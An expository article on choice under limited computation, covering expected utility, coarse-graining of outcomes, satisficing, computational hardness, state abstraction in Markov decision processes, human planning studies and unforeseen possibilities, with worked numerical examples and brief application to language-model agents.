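# Choice under limited computation: coarse-graining, satisficing and metareasoning in AI agents

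## Why an agent cannot list every outcome

Choice under limited computation is the study of how an agent should act when it cannot work out everything that bears on its decision. The subject grew out of decision theory, which ranks acts by how good and how probable their possible outcomes are. That ranking requires a complete list of acts and outcomes, which no person, firm or machine has. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed that an agent could instead merge outcomes into a few categories (coarse-graining), look at a sample of them, stop at the first option that is good enough (satisficing), or weigh the benefit of each further step of thinking against the time and computation it takes (metareasoning). The problem is now a practical one for AI agents built on language models, because the computation they use to plan and act costs money and has to fit a budget.

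### The decision table

Decision theorists describe a choice in terms of acts, states and outcomes. Acts are what the agent can do, states are what the world may be like, and an outcome is what results from one act in one state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella:

| | It rains (probability 0.6) | It stays dry (probability 0.4) |
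|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 |

The numbers in the cells are utilities, which measure how strongly the walker prefers one outcome to another. The expected utility of an act A is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, with each outcome o weighted by its probability given that act:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o), summed over every outcome o.

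Taking the umbrella comes to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it to 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. (Decision theorists disagree about what "given that act" means when an act is evidence about the state without influencing it. Umbrellas have no bearing on the weather, so the dispute makes no difference here.)

Ranking the outcomes is not enough. If the walker keeps the same order but puts wet at 2, encumbered at 4 and free at 8, the sums become 4 for taking the umbrella and 4.4 for leaving it, so the advice changes from taking it to leaving it. The agent therefore needs a number for every outcome and a probability for every state, and the states have to cover everything that might happen without overlapping. These requirements are easy to meet when the choice is only whether to take an umbrella.

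Listing every outcome stops being easy once an agent has to choose a sequence of moves. An agent with 10 possible moves at each of 12 steps has 10^12 sequences to choose from. A machine that evaluated a million of them per second would need about 11.5 days. With 16 steps, it would need about 317 years. These figures assume that each move has only one possible result. If each move can have either of two results, the number of possible courses of events over 12 steps rises to 20^12, or about 4 × 10^15.

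The number of columns grows as fast as the number of rows. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a robot that assigns probabilities and utilities to only 50 logically independent propositions. Those propositions can be true or false in 2^50 combinations, over a quadrillion, and without further assumptions the robot needs a probability and a utility for each combination.

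Structure reduces this a good deal. If the robot cares about only 20 of the propositions, and the value of a combination is the sum of the values of its parts, 40 stored numbers can replace 2^20 utilities. Probabilities can be simplified in a similar way where propositions are independent, but often they are not, as when warm weather makes both open windows and people in the street more likely. According to the textbook, exact maximization is generally infeasible even with many such assumptions. Leonard Savage, who gave the theory its fullest classical statement, meant it for "small worlds", simplified models that the agent sets up for the decision at hand.

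### Four shortages

An agent can fail to complete the full table in four ways, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

There may be too many outcomes to list. A patient choosing between surgery and waiting has only two options, and could describe any particular way either might turn out, but could never list them all if each outcome includes the years that follow.

An agent may also have too many options to list. Someone planning a round trip through 20 towns can look up the length of any given route, so each option has a single known outcome, but there are about 6 × 10^16 routes. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that even a person on the way to the shop could at any moment turn round, start running, check their shoelaces or hum the national anthem.

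An agent may also leave out an outcome because it has never thought of it, a condition decision theorists call unawareness. Suppose the walker's table has no column for a gust that turns the umbrella inside out. The gust is then left out of the sum, whereas an outcome with a low probability would still be included. Doing the arithmetic faster doesn't add the missing column. Options can be missing in the same way, as when a shopper forgets to buy soap.

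The remaining difficulty is that an agent may not yet have computed the relevant conclusions, which can happen even when the table is complete and tiny. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* imagines an offer of £100 for the prime factors of 82,717, with ten seconds to answer. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic that everybody accepts, so an agent who obeyed the probability calculus would be confident of it, but hardly any real person would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes Savage on the same difficulty. To comply fully with the theory, a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute that digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that the attempt would lead to paradox but could not show it.

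The idealization behind this problem is that an agent knows everything that follows from what it already knows, which philosophers call logical omniscience. Real agents are not logically omniscient, and it is not obvious what probability they should assign to a digit that they could compute but have not computed.

### Criterion and procedure

Expected utility can still be useful to a real agent, because the rule can serve either as a criterion that determines which act is best or as a procedure for finding that act. An agent using it as a procedure would write out the table, fill in the numbers, multiply and compare. The encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* defends the rule only as a criterion, a standard for assessing what decision procedures produce. On this view, rational agents choose as if they maximized expected utility, and they need not have the concept.

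The umbrella example shows that an agent can choose the act with the highest expected utility without calculating expected utilities. If p is the probability of rain, taking the umbrella has expected utility 5 and leaving it has 10 × (1 − p), so taking it is better whenever p is above one half. A walker who takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not will therefore pick the best act every time, without multiplying anything. Habits and plans can work the same way. Someone who has decided to go to the shop will usually do best by carrying on, without reconsidering at every corner.

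*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests, in an exercise, that explicit calculation is generally not the best act. In the example, an agent can turn left, turn right, or first calculate which turn is better and then take it. Calculating leads to the better turn but uses time and effort, so taking that turn directly would be better.

The argument is sound for an ideal agent, which already knows which turn is better because, under the theory's assumptions, it knows everything its evidence entails. The argument is little help to a driver who doesn't know. The criterion alone doesn't require an agent to list outcomes, but it doesn't supply a method for choosing either. An agent that meets it without calculating must do so through something else, such as a well-adapted habit, a designer's earlier calculations, or luck, which wouldn't make the agent rational. The criterion is still useful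 for comparing methods. Some computer scientists apply it to whole programs instead of single acts, under the name bounded optimality.

### Simon's programme

The economist Herbert Simon's 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* strongly influenced the search for methods that a limited agent could carry out. Simon described the task as replacing "the global rationality of economic man" with a kind of rational behaviour "compatible with the access to information and the computational capacities" that organisms have in the environments where they live. In 1957 he gave the idea its usual name, bounded rationality.

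Simon noted that the classical rules of choice require an agent to specify every outcome exactly, which leaves no room for "unanticipated consequences". The agent must also be able to rank any two outcomes and, to maximize expected value, assign a definite probability to each. He saw no evidence that people perform such computations in choices that are at all complex.

Herbert Simon proposed treating the agent's limits as part of the problem. A limit on computing capacity restricts what an agent can do, just as top speed restricts an animal, even though the computing limit is internal to the agent. He separated the alternatives open to an agent from the smaller set that it "considers", and allowed that set to grow when nothing in it proves acceptable. He also let the agent start with a rough idea of which acts lead to which outcomes, refine it only where a good result seems within reach,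 and take the first satisfactory alternative it finds.

Simon used chess as his test case. He roughly estimated that sixteen moves in the middle game, eight by each player, allow about 10^24 legal variations. Using the method just described, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each of two positions. An earlier draft for the RAND Corporation (Simon, 1953) contains the stronger claim that about 100 lines were enough for a complete analysis, but the published version omits that claim. Two positions analysed by the method's inventor are weak evidence about chess in general, but they show that a search can shrink by more than twenty orders of magnitude when the player looks for a good move without trying to prove that it is the best.

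Simon's central argument was that an agent does not in general know how much time and effort further search will take. He granted that an agent who could measure these in the same units as the pay-off could subtract them from it, maximize the difference, and so work out the optimal point to stop searching. Much of the later disagreement between advocates of satisficing and advocates of metareasoning is about whether agents do in general lack this knowledge.

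### How hard exact choice can be

Simon argued from common experience. Complexity theory supports the same conclusion with proofs that no fast method exists. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026), a recent preprint, gives such a proof, which holds even when few of the problem's quantities are large.

Liu varies only the evidence and holds fixed the decision table, which consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of acts, the prior probabilities and the utilities. The agent observes a signal and has a full description of the process that produced it, a circuit that takes the state and some random bits as input and outputs a string. But the agent does not know the probability of that signal in each state. Similarly, an investor may understand how a company's accounts are produced and still not know how likely these particular accounts would be if the company were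 failing. The agent's task is to update on the signal by Bayes' rule and pick the act with the highest expected utility.

If one act is best in every state, the task is trivial, since the agent can ignore the signal. In every other case, Liu proves, no algorithm can make the exact choice for all processes and all signals in polynomial time, provided that P ≠ PP. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, and P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The class PP includes problems such as deciding whether a logical formula is true under more than half of all the ways of setting its variables to true or false. A formula with n variables has 2^n such settings, and nobody knows a fast general method for solving the problem. P ≠ PP is a safe assumption by the standards of the field, because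 it follows from the more famous conjecture that P ≠ NP and could hold even if that conjecture failed.

The proof turns a majority question, which asks whether a formula is true under more than half of its settings, into a choice. In the umbrella example, the walker's best act changes when the probability of rain passes one half. Given a formula that is true under a fraction z of its settings, we can build a process whose signal moves the probability of rain to 0.4 + 0.2z. Taking the umbrella is then the better act if z is above one half, and leaving it is better if z is below. A walker who always chose correctly and quickly would therefore have a fast way to answer majority questions. (The full proof adds a small adjustment so that z never falls exactly on one half.) The difficulty comes entirely from conclusions not yet computed, rather than from the number of outcomes or options, since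 it arises with only two acts, two states and two possible signals.

Accepting a nearly best act does not help if the guarantee must hold after every signal. Liu shows that, if P ≠ NP, no fast deterministic method can guarantee a larger share of the best attainable expected utility than the agent could secure by doing the same thing every time. For the walker, that share is one half, secured by always carrying the umbrella. Liu requires utilities to be positive, so the zero in the table has to become a small positive number. The exact figure matters little, since it depends on where the utility scale has its zero, which decision theorists regard as arbitrary.

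It is less clear how much this matters for a practical agent. The theorem concerns the worst case, and Liu notes explicitly that particular processes may be easy to interpret. Polynomial time describes how running time grows with the size of the problem, so a method that isn't polynomial may still be quick on the problems an agent actually meets. If good average performance with high probability is enough, and the number of possible signals is modest, an agent can simulate the process many times, count the results and come close to the best choice. The theorem does rule out a fast general method that is always exactly right, even for an agent whose table is complete.

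### Language-model agents

A language model on its own turns one text into another and keeps nothing between calls. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes a language-model agent as a persistent loop around such a model. In each round, software gives the model a goal and the latest observations. The model writes out some reasoning and requests an action, such as a web search or a command to run. The software carries out this "tool call" and adds the result to the input for the next round. The model can draw on what it learned in training and on whatever fits in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at one time, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Anything else has to stay in files or some other store until the agent fetches it. Such an agent has no ready-made decision table. It has to come up with its own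 courses of action and work out along the way what its tools will do, whereas a classical planning program searches through acts and effects that engineers wrote down in advance. The language-model agent is therefore open to all four shortages at once, and Foster accordingly proposes bounded rationality as the theory to build on. The limits are unusually easy to see because the operator can set them as numbers of tokens or tool calls, or as amounts of money or time. Under a fixed allowance, each token the agent uses to consider another option leaves one fewer for carrying out the option it picks.

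## Merging many outcomes into a few categories

An agent can shrink a decision table by merging its columns. The walker with the umbrella did so without remark: "it rains" covers a drizzle at noon, a thunderstorm at six and endless other kinds of wet weather, and the table gives them all the same utility. Coarse-graining of this kind relies on a partition, which is a division of the possibilities into categories that don't overlap. Each category is a cell. (A possibility that the agent has never thought of lies in no cell, so merging does nothing about it.)

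### Small and grand worlds

Savage contrasted his simplified small worlds with the grand world, a complete description in which each state specifies everything that matters to the agent. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, give the example of somebody who accepts a safe million dollars. This act has one outcome in the small world, but in the grand world it is a gamble, because a lawsuit, an illness or a stock market crash may cancel the gain, and life may also go far better than expected.

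No agent can work through the grand world, so it needs some reason to think that the small one leads to the same choice. Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, work out conditions under which it does. Take a homeowner in Houston who is deciding whether to buy flood insurance. She thinks about hurricanes and the insurance, and ignores the rest of her life. Suppose that the part she considers contributes a utility u, that the part she ignores contributes v, and that her total utility has the form

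u + v + k · u · v, where k is a constant.

If k is zero, the ignored part adds the same expected amount to every option, so leaving it out doesn't change the ranking. If k is not zero, one plus k times the total equals (1 + ku)(1 + kv), where both factors are positive. If hurricanes are statistically independent of everything she ignores, the expected value of this product is the product of the two expected values. The ignored part then multiplies every option's figure by the same positive number, so the ranking again doesn't change.

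Grant and Quiggin show that this form covers the familiar case in which all outcomes are sums of money and the person's attitude to a given gamble doesn't change with wealth. Independence is harder to satisfy. If the hurricane that floods the house would also close the homeowner's workplace, she would lose her home and her income together, and a table that omits her job would understate the insurance's value to her. She can't check for such links without thinking about her job, which she was trying to leave out.

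### When merging changes nothing

Where the details do bear on the choice, an agent can average over them. Expected utility permits this without any loss. For a cell C, let P_A(C) be the probability that act A leads to some outcome in C, and define the utility of the cell as the probability-weighted mean of its members:

U_A(C) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o) / P_A(C), summed over the outcomes o in C.

Multiplying U_A(C) by P_A(C) gives what the members of the cell contributed to the original sum. Summing these products over all cells therefore gives EU(A) however finely the agent divides the possibilities, a property called partition invariance.

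Suppose a trader outside a football ground has room on the stall for souvenirs of the home team (act A) or of the visitors (act B). The takings depend on the result:

| | Home win (0.3) | Away win (0.2) | Draw (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: home souvenirs | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| B: visitors' souvenirs | 2 | 8 | 5 |

Act A has expected utility 3 + 0 + 2 = 5.0 and act B has 0.6 + 1.6 + 2.5 = 4.7, so the trader should stock home souvenirs. Merging the two kinds of win gives one cell, "somebody wins", with probability 0.5. The cell's weighted mean utility is (0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 0) / 0.5 = 6 for act A and (0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 8) / 0.5 = 4.4 for act B. The expected utilities are still 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 5.0 for act A and 0.5 × 4.4 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.7 for act B.

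A hurried trader might instead take the plain average of the two numbers in each row, which is 5 for both acts (10 and 0 for one, 2 and 8 for the other). The totals become 4.5 for home souvenirs and 5.0 for visitors' souvenirs, so the trader now picks the worse act. Plain averaging treats home and away wins as equally likely, which overstates the chance of an away win and so favours visitors' souvenirs.

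The cell has one value for act A and another for act B, so an agent can't assign a single utility to a category and reuse it for every act. The same problem arises with categories of outcomes. Suppose the patient choosing between surgery and waiting groups minor complications (utility 8) and serious ones (utility 2) together as "complications". If nine in ten complications are minor after surgery but only one in ten is minor after waiting, the category has an expected utility of 7.4 for surgery and 2.6 for waiting, so no single figure is right for both.

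This makes lossless merging less useful than it looks. To find the 6, the trader had to multiply 0.3 by 10 and 0.2 by 0, which is the work that merging was supposed to save. An agent that cannot go through the members of a cell cannot compute their weighted mean, so merging saves effort only if the agent can get the mean another way. For example, a trader who remembers the average takings for each kind of stock from past matches that somebody won may know the 6 and the 4.4 without ever having separated home wins from away wins. Those averages are right for today only if the past matches had the same mix of home and away wins.

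### How much a rough category can cost

An agent often knows roughly how much utilities vary within a cell, even if it doesn't know their average. This is enough to limit the loss from merging outcomes. Suppose that, for each act, the utilities within any one cell differ by at most d, and that the agent has the probabilities of the cells right. For each act, the agent gives each cell a value anywhere between the lowest and the highest utility in that cell, for instance by looking at one member and ignoring the rest.

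The true weighted mean also lies between the lowest and highest utility, so the agent's value for a cell is wrong by at most d. The estimate of an act's expected utility is an average of such values, so it too is wrong by at most d. Write EU′ for the estimates, let A* be the act that is really best, and let A′ be the act with the highest estimate. Then

EU(A*) ≤ EU′(A*) + d ≤ EU′(A′) + d ≤ EU(A′) + 2d.

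The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step uses the fact that A′ has the highest estimate. The chosen act is therefore at most 2d worse than the best one. By the same reasoning, if one act's estimate exceeds every other by more than 2d, that act must be the best.

The trader's cell was a poor one by this measure. The takings from home souvenirs vary by 10 within "somebody wins", so d is 10 and the guarantee allows a loss of 20, which is more than the trader could lose by any choice. The actual loss was only 0.3, but the plain average still reversed the ranking, because it undervalued act A by 0.5 and overvalued act B by 0.3, a combined error of 0.8 that exceeds A's true lead of 0.3. Merging a two-goal home win with a three-goal home win would probably change the takings very little, so the trader could ignore the difference. A cell is good when every act under consideration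 has similar consequences across its states, which may not be true of states that are alike in other ways.

An agent can group options as well as outcomes. *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty* (Gottwald and Braun, 2019) shows that choosing a group first and then an option within it can take less computation than a single choice among all the options.

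### Rules that depend on the division

Some philosophers reject expected utility because it leaves no room for a dislike of risk itself. Lara Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, starts with the utility of an act's worst outcome and adds the increase in utility from each outcome to the next better one, weighted by r(p). Here p is the probability of getting at least the better outcome, and the function r expresses the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A standard example of a cautious agent uses r(p) = p², which gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome.

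Thoma and Weisberg show that merging outcomes can change the value this rule gives a gamble. Their example has outcomes worth 0, 1 and 2, each with probability 1/3. The chance of getting at least 1 is 2/3 and the chance of getting 2 is 1/3, so the gamble is worth 0 + (2/3)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 1 = 5/9. If the outcomes worth 0 and 1 are merged into one cell, each has probability 1/2 within it, so the rule values the cell at 0 + (1/2)² × 1 = 1/4. The merged gamble gives 1/4 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3, so it is worth 1/4 + (1/3)² × (2 − 1/4) = 4/9.

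Only the number of outcomes on the agent's list has changed, and the gamble's ordinary expected utility is 1 in both cases. But an agent who could have a certain utility of 1/2 instead would take the gamble after listing three outcomes and refuse it after listing two.

Buchak accepts that her rule applies only to the grand world, in which outcomes specify everything the agent cares about. Thoma and Weisberg object that the case for the rule came from small worlds. The best-known support for the rule is the Allais paradox. Of the four gambles below, most people prefer A to B, and many of them also prefer C to D. This combination violates expected utility theory. The middle column gives the gambles' risk-weighted values, with r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million. These values match the common preferences. For the last column, Thoma and Weisberg replaced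 each sum of money with a range of possible lives, whose utilities follow a bell curve centred on the original utility with a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Gamble | Small world | Grand world |
|---|---|---|
| A: $1 million for certain | 1 | 0.887 |
| B: 89% chance of $1 million, 10% of $5 million, 1% of nothing | 0.9901 | 0.900 |
| C: 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing | 0.02 | −0.073 |
| D: 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 0.0121 | −0.079 |

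In the grand world, B becomes preferable to A because A is no longer a sure thing. This result depends on the spread. The usual preferences return with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a slightly more cautious r. Thoma and Weisberg reply that so small a spread is implausible, because it would mean a person is almost certain that no later misfortune could cancel out the benefit of gaining a million dollars.

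A defender could instead let agents decide for themselves how much detail counts, but then the same agent would choose differently whenever interest rates or illness happened to come up in conversation. Thoma and Weisberg recommend ordinary expected utility for agents who must use a small table, even if the risk-weighted rule is the right ideal. Buchak herself notes that, on plausible assumptions, the two rules lead to much the same choices in the grand world. Expected utility ranks the options the same way in the small table as in the large one, so using it in the small table better approximates what either rule would choose in the grand world. The recommendation assumes that the agent has the right average for each cell.

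### Judging a category by its worst member

When an agent has no idea how likely each member of a category is, it could value the category by its worst member. *Coarse Descriptions and Cautious Preferences* (Piermont and Pivato, 2024) develops this idea for verbal descriptions, which always leave details open. "Banana" covers both ripe and overripe bananas, and "minor side effects" in a language model's plan covers many different effects. Somebody negotiating a contract has good reason to consider the worst reading of a clause, since the other side may later use it.

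Piermont and Pivato show that an agent with a complete and consistent ranking of descriptions behaves as though it compared their worst instances if the ranking meets two conditions. First, the agent must rank a more specific description at least as high as a vaguer one that includes it. Second, if the agent strictly prefers each of two descriptions to a third, it must also strictly prefer "one or the other" to the third.

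The specificity condition gives odd results when no adversary is involved. It requires the agent to like "rotten apple" at least as much as "apple", because "rotten apple" is more specific. This makes sense if an adversary will pick the apple, since the adversary would pick a rotten one anyway. But for an ordinary shopper, learning that the apple is rotten is bad news. Piermont and Pivato tie their rule to cautious settings such as contracts, hostile legislatures and offices where people fear blame. They add that a mirror-image rule based on the best case fits better if the agent or an ally will choose the instance.

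If the trader compares only the worst results, visitors' souvenirs are the better choice, because their worst result is 2 rather than 0. This ranking is the same for every partition, because the lowest of the cells' lowest values is always the lowest value overall. The rule also needs no probabilities, so the trader would make the same choice even if an away win had a one-in-a-million chance. That is far too cautious for someone who runs a stall every week.

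A compromise is to value each cell by its worst member and then weight the cells by their probabilities. With the wins merged, home souvenirs come to 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 and visitors' souvenirs to 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5. With all three results kept separate, the same procedure gives 5.0 and 4.7. The procedure is therefore not partition invariant, and coarser cells make the agent more cautious. But it never overstates an act's expected utility, so the last step in the chain of inequalities above adds nothing, and the greatest possible loss falls from 2d to d.

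### Coarse categories and scarce data

Al-Najjar and Pai (2014), in *Coarse decision making and overfitting*, give a reason for merging that would apply even to an agent with unlimited computing power. They model people who could use a rule that responds to every detail of their information but choose a coarser one because they have to learn from limited data. A rule with many categories can overfit, which means that it fits past cases closely but does badly on new ones because part of what it fits is chance.

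Suppose the trader has records of 100 matches. With two equally common categories, each contains 50 matches, and the typical error in a category's average is about 0.14 times the standard deviation of the takings. If the trader splits the records into 50 categories by score, weather and opponent, each contains only two matches, and the typical error rises to about 0.71 standard deviations. The matches within each finer category are more alike, so d is smaller, but the trader knows much less about what each category is worth.

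In Al-Najjar and Pai's model, how coarse the rule should be depends mainly on the amount of data. Higher stakes can make the agent choose an even coarser rule, whereas a theory in which agents weigh accuracy against the effort of thinking would normally predict a more detailed one. The conclusion depends on their assumption that people want inferences that are robust in the sense of classical statistics. A Bayesian with well-founded prior probabilities could keep the fine categories and use data from neighbouring categories to improve estimates for the sparse ones, though this requires more computation.

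Computer scientists face the same trade-off when they build learning systems. *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kulesza and Singh, 2015) proposes a statistical test for choosing the level of detail. The test has a guarantee that holds for a finite amount of data if the candidate categories meet certain assumptions.

### Merging states in a plan

The trader chooses once. A robot that crosses a building chooses again at every step, and each choice affects which choices come later. The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process. It consists of

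- a finite set of states, which here are situations the agent can be in at a given moment;
- a finite set of acts;
- the probability T(s, a, s′) that act a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward R(s, a) for taking act a in state s;
- a discount factor γ, normally below 1, by which the agent multiplies rewards for each step it has to wait.

A policy assigns an act to every state. Let V*(s) be the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from state s if it acts optimally. The value of taking act a first and acting optimally afterwards is

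Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) · V*(s′), summed over every state s′.

Computers can solve these problems in time polynomial in the number of states, but that number can grow exponentially, as it did for the robot with 50 propositions. It also multiplies with each further object a robot has to move. Researchers therefore merge states into groups, or cells, a method called state abstraction. Each cell becomes a single state of a smaller process, with rewards and transition probabilities averaged over its members. The agent solves the smaller process and then, in each real state, takes the action the solution prescribes for that state's cell.

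*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) brings existing criteria for merging states into one framework, with five kinds of exact abstraction. One kind merges two states only if each act has the same reward in both and the same probability of moving to each group of merged states. Another requires only that each act have the same Q* value in both states. Both kinds preserve optimal behaviour.

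Jong and Stone proposed a looser criterion, policy irrelevance, under which the agent ignores a feature of the state if the best act doesn't depend on it. Sharing a best act may not be enough when the agent plans with the merged states. Suppose the best act in each of two towns is to stay at the inn, but one inn is excellent and the other is infested. The rule "stay at the inn" is all a traveller needs once in town, but a traveller at the crossroads who has merged the towns cannot tell which road to take.

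Exact merging can sometimes make a problem much smaller. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) describe a grid 10 squares high and 4 wide, in which the agent can move left, right or up and earns a reward only at the top. Every square in a row is equally good, so each row can be merged into one state, reducing 40 states to 10. Ten would still be enough if the grid were a million squares wide. Often, though, no two states match exactly, and finding those that do may require the optimal Q* values, which an agent would know only after solving the original problem. The trader's weighted mean raised the same difficulty. Jong and Stone say that discovering structure is harder than learning what to do, and suggest finding useful merges in easy tasks and applying them to hard ones.

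Abel and colleagues instead let the agent merge states that are merely similar. Suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that two states share a cell only if their Q* values differ by at most ε for every act. Let π be the policy that the agent gets by solving the merged process, whatever weights it used for the averages. Then, for every state s,

V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)².

The proof extends the argument for the 2d bound. Values in the merged process are off by at most ε at each step, and these errors add up over the discounted future to at most ε / (1 − γ). With this bound in place of d, the agent loses at most 2ε / (1 − γ) by a single choice. It makes such a choice at every step, so its total discounted loss is at most 2ε / (1 − γ)².

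The guarantee is weak for an agent that looks far ahead. With γ = 0.95, the value Abel and colleagues used in their experiments, the bound is 800ε. No policy can earn more than 1 / (1 − γ) = 20, so the bound carries no information once ε reaches 0.025. An agent that hasn't solved the problem can more easily compare rewards and transition probabilities than Q* values, and Abel and colleagues prove a bound for that case too:

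(2ε + 2γε(N − 1)) / (1 − γ)³, where N is the number of states.

The criterion that is easier to check has a far weaker guarantee. For 100 states and γ = 0.95, the bound is about 1.5 million times ε, so rewards and probabilities would have to agree to within about 0.000013 for the guarantee to rule anything out.

Merging can work much better in practice than these worst cases suggest. Abel and colleagues tested it on five small problems. In a taxi task, raising ε from 0.02 to 0.025 reduced the number of states without any loss of value, although the bound at 0.02 would allow a loss of 16 out of 20. Beyond 0.025 performance fell sharply, apparently because the agent had lost some detail it needed to complete the journey. In a randomly generated problem with 100 states, no two states were exactly alike, and value declined smoothly as the cells grew, since many other policies were nearly as good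 as the best. The experiments show how much detail a plan can do without, but not whether merging saves computation, because the researchers solved each problem completely before deciding which states to merge.

When states are merged into cells, where an agent goes next may depend on which state within its current cell it is in, and therefore on how it got there. The cells then don't form a true Markov decision process, so standard proofs that learning succeeds don't carry over directly to an agent that has to learn the merged process from experience.

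### What people leave out when they plan

People plan in complicated surroundings all the time, so they must have some way of simplifying. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, asked whether they simplify well. In their model, a planner picks a subset of the causes and effects in a task and plans as though the rest didn't exist. Someone crossing a living room might think about the coffee table and forget the couch. The value of a simplified picture c is

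U(π_c) − |c|,

where π_c is the best plan according to the picture, U(π_c) is how well that plan does in the real room, couch included, and |c| is the number of causes and effects in the picture. Leaving out the couch amounts to merging rooms that have a couch there with rooms that don't.

Ho and colleagues tested the model with mazes in which participants moved a dot to a goal past fixed walls in the middle and seven obstacles that changed from maze to maze. The model assigns a penalty of one unit to each step and to each obstacle included in the picture of the maze. An obstacle is therefore worth including roughly when ignoring it would lengthen the route by more than one step. In the first experiment, 161 people each completed 12 mazes and, after each one, rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. The ratings tended to be high for obstacles the model included and low for those it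 left out.

Such ratings could reflect where people happened to look or move. Another experiment, with 78 participants, used mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but important for finding it. Afterwards, participants saw two possible obstacles and chose the one that had been in the maze. The model predicted both their accuracy and their confidence. Ho and colleagues then ran two control groups. One group looked at the same patterns for the same length of time while doing an unrelated task. The other followed a trail of crumbs along an earlier participant's path, making the same moves without planning them. The model still helped to explain the planners' memories after the researchers accounted for what both control groups remembered.

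In another version, the obstacles stayed hidden until the participant moved the mouse over them, and the model predicted which ones people uncovered and for how long. The researchers also compared the model with ten other explanations, including ordinary search through possible routes and distance from the path. Across nine measures, removing the model from the statistical analysis worsened the fit more than removing any of the other explanations, or all but one of them.

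Ho and colleagues conclude that people "optimally balance" complexity against usefulness. The evidence supports the weaker claim that people tend to notice and remember the obstacles that an ideal simplifier would keep. The researchers assumed a penalty of one step per obstacle, and nobody measured how much mental effort an extra obstacle requires. The model also doesn't explain how people find a good simplified picture of the maze. To derive its predictions, the researchers computed a plan for each of the 128 subsets of the seven obstacles, whereas planning with the full maze would have taken one computation. They acknowledge that people presumably do something else.

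*"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model in which the planner starts simulating events with almost nothing in its representation of the scene. It looks where the simulation leads and adds an object only when this search flags it as relevant. The model includes a small share of the objects and still makes useful predictions, without having to compare whole representations with one another.

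## Outcomes the agent has not thought of

Merging outcomes doesn't help an agent that has left out a possibility, like a trader who has never thought that the match might be called off. Economists and philosophers disagree on how an agent should handle possibilities it can't identify, and how it should revise its beliefs when it discovers one.

### States treated as one and states left out

Guerdjikova and Quiggin (2020), in *Financial Market Equilibrium with Bounded Awareness*, distinguish two kinds of limited awareness: coarse awareness, where the agent treats distinct states as one, and restricted awareness, where the agent leaves some states out. In their example, an investor can buy a bond, which always pays 1, or a share, which pays more than 1 in a boom and nothing in a slump. The odds are good enough that a fully aware investor with ordinary risk aversion would hold some of each.

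An investor with coarse awareness doesn't distinguish booms from slumps. She can't describe an asset, such as a share, that pays in one but not the other, so she buys only bonds. An investor with restricted awareness may have thought of booms but never of slumps. He gives the boom probability 1, concludes that the share always pays more than bonds, and puts all his money into it.

Coarse awareness doesn't harm an agent that has the right averages for its cells, because expected utility is partition invariant. Restricted awareness generally distorts the probabilities too, because the agent spreads the probability of the missing states over the states it does consider. However, Guerdjikova and Quiggin show that an investor who distinguishes more states but misjudges their probabilities can lose out in the long run to one who distinguishes fewer states and judges their probabilities correctly.

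In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson describe a tenant who is deciding whether to buy a flat and has considered only whether her rent will go up. When she realizes that her landlord might sell, her decision table gains a column, which they call expansion. When she realizes that interest rates matter too, the existing columns split, which they call refinement. They say she had been unaware that her landlord might sell, although she has surely heard of landlords selling flats. On their definition, an agent is aware of a possibility only if she could take it into account in the present decision without further evidence or reflection. Failing to think of a familiar possibility can therefore affect a choice in the same way as lacking a scientific concept, as early industrialists lacked the idea of a global greenhouse effect.

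### A column for "something else"

An agent that suspects its table is incomplete can add a column for "something else". This catch-all column contains every possibility the agent hasn't listed, so the columns now cover everything that might happen. Like any other column, it needs a probability and, for each act, a utility.

Suppose the walker with the umbrella gives "something else" the probability c and scales down the probabilities of rain and dry weather in proportion. Let x be the utility of taking the umbrella if something else happens, and y the utility of leaving it. In the original table, taking the umbrella came to 5 and leaving it to 4, so taking it is now better if

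(1 − c) · 5 + c · x > (1 − c) · 4 + c · y, which means y − x < (1 − c) / c.

With c = 0.05, the limit is 19. Utilities in the table run from 0 to 10, so if no unforeseen outcome lies outside that range, the walker should take the umbrella whatever x and y are. With c = 0.2, the limit falls to 4, and the walker has to know something about the value of unforeseen events. If those events could be far better or worse than anything in the table, even a small c does not guarantee that taking the umbrella is the right choice.

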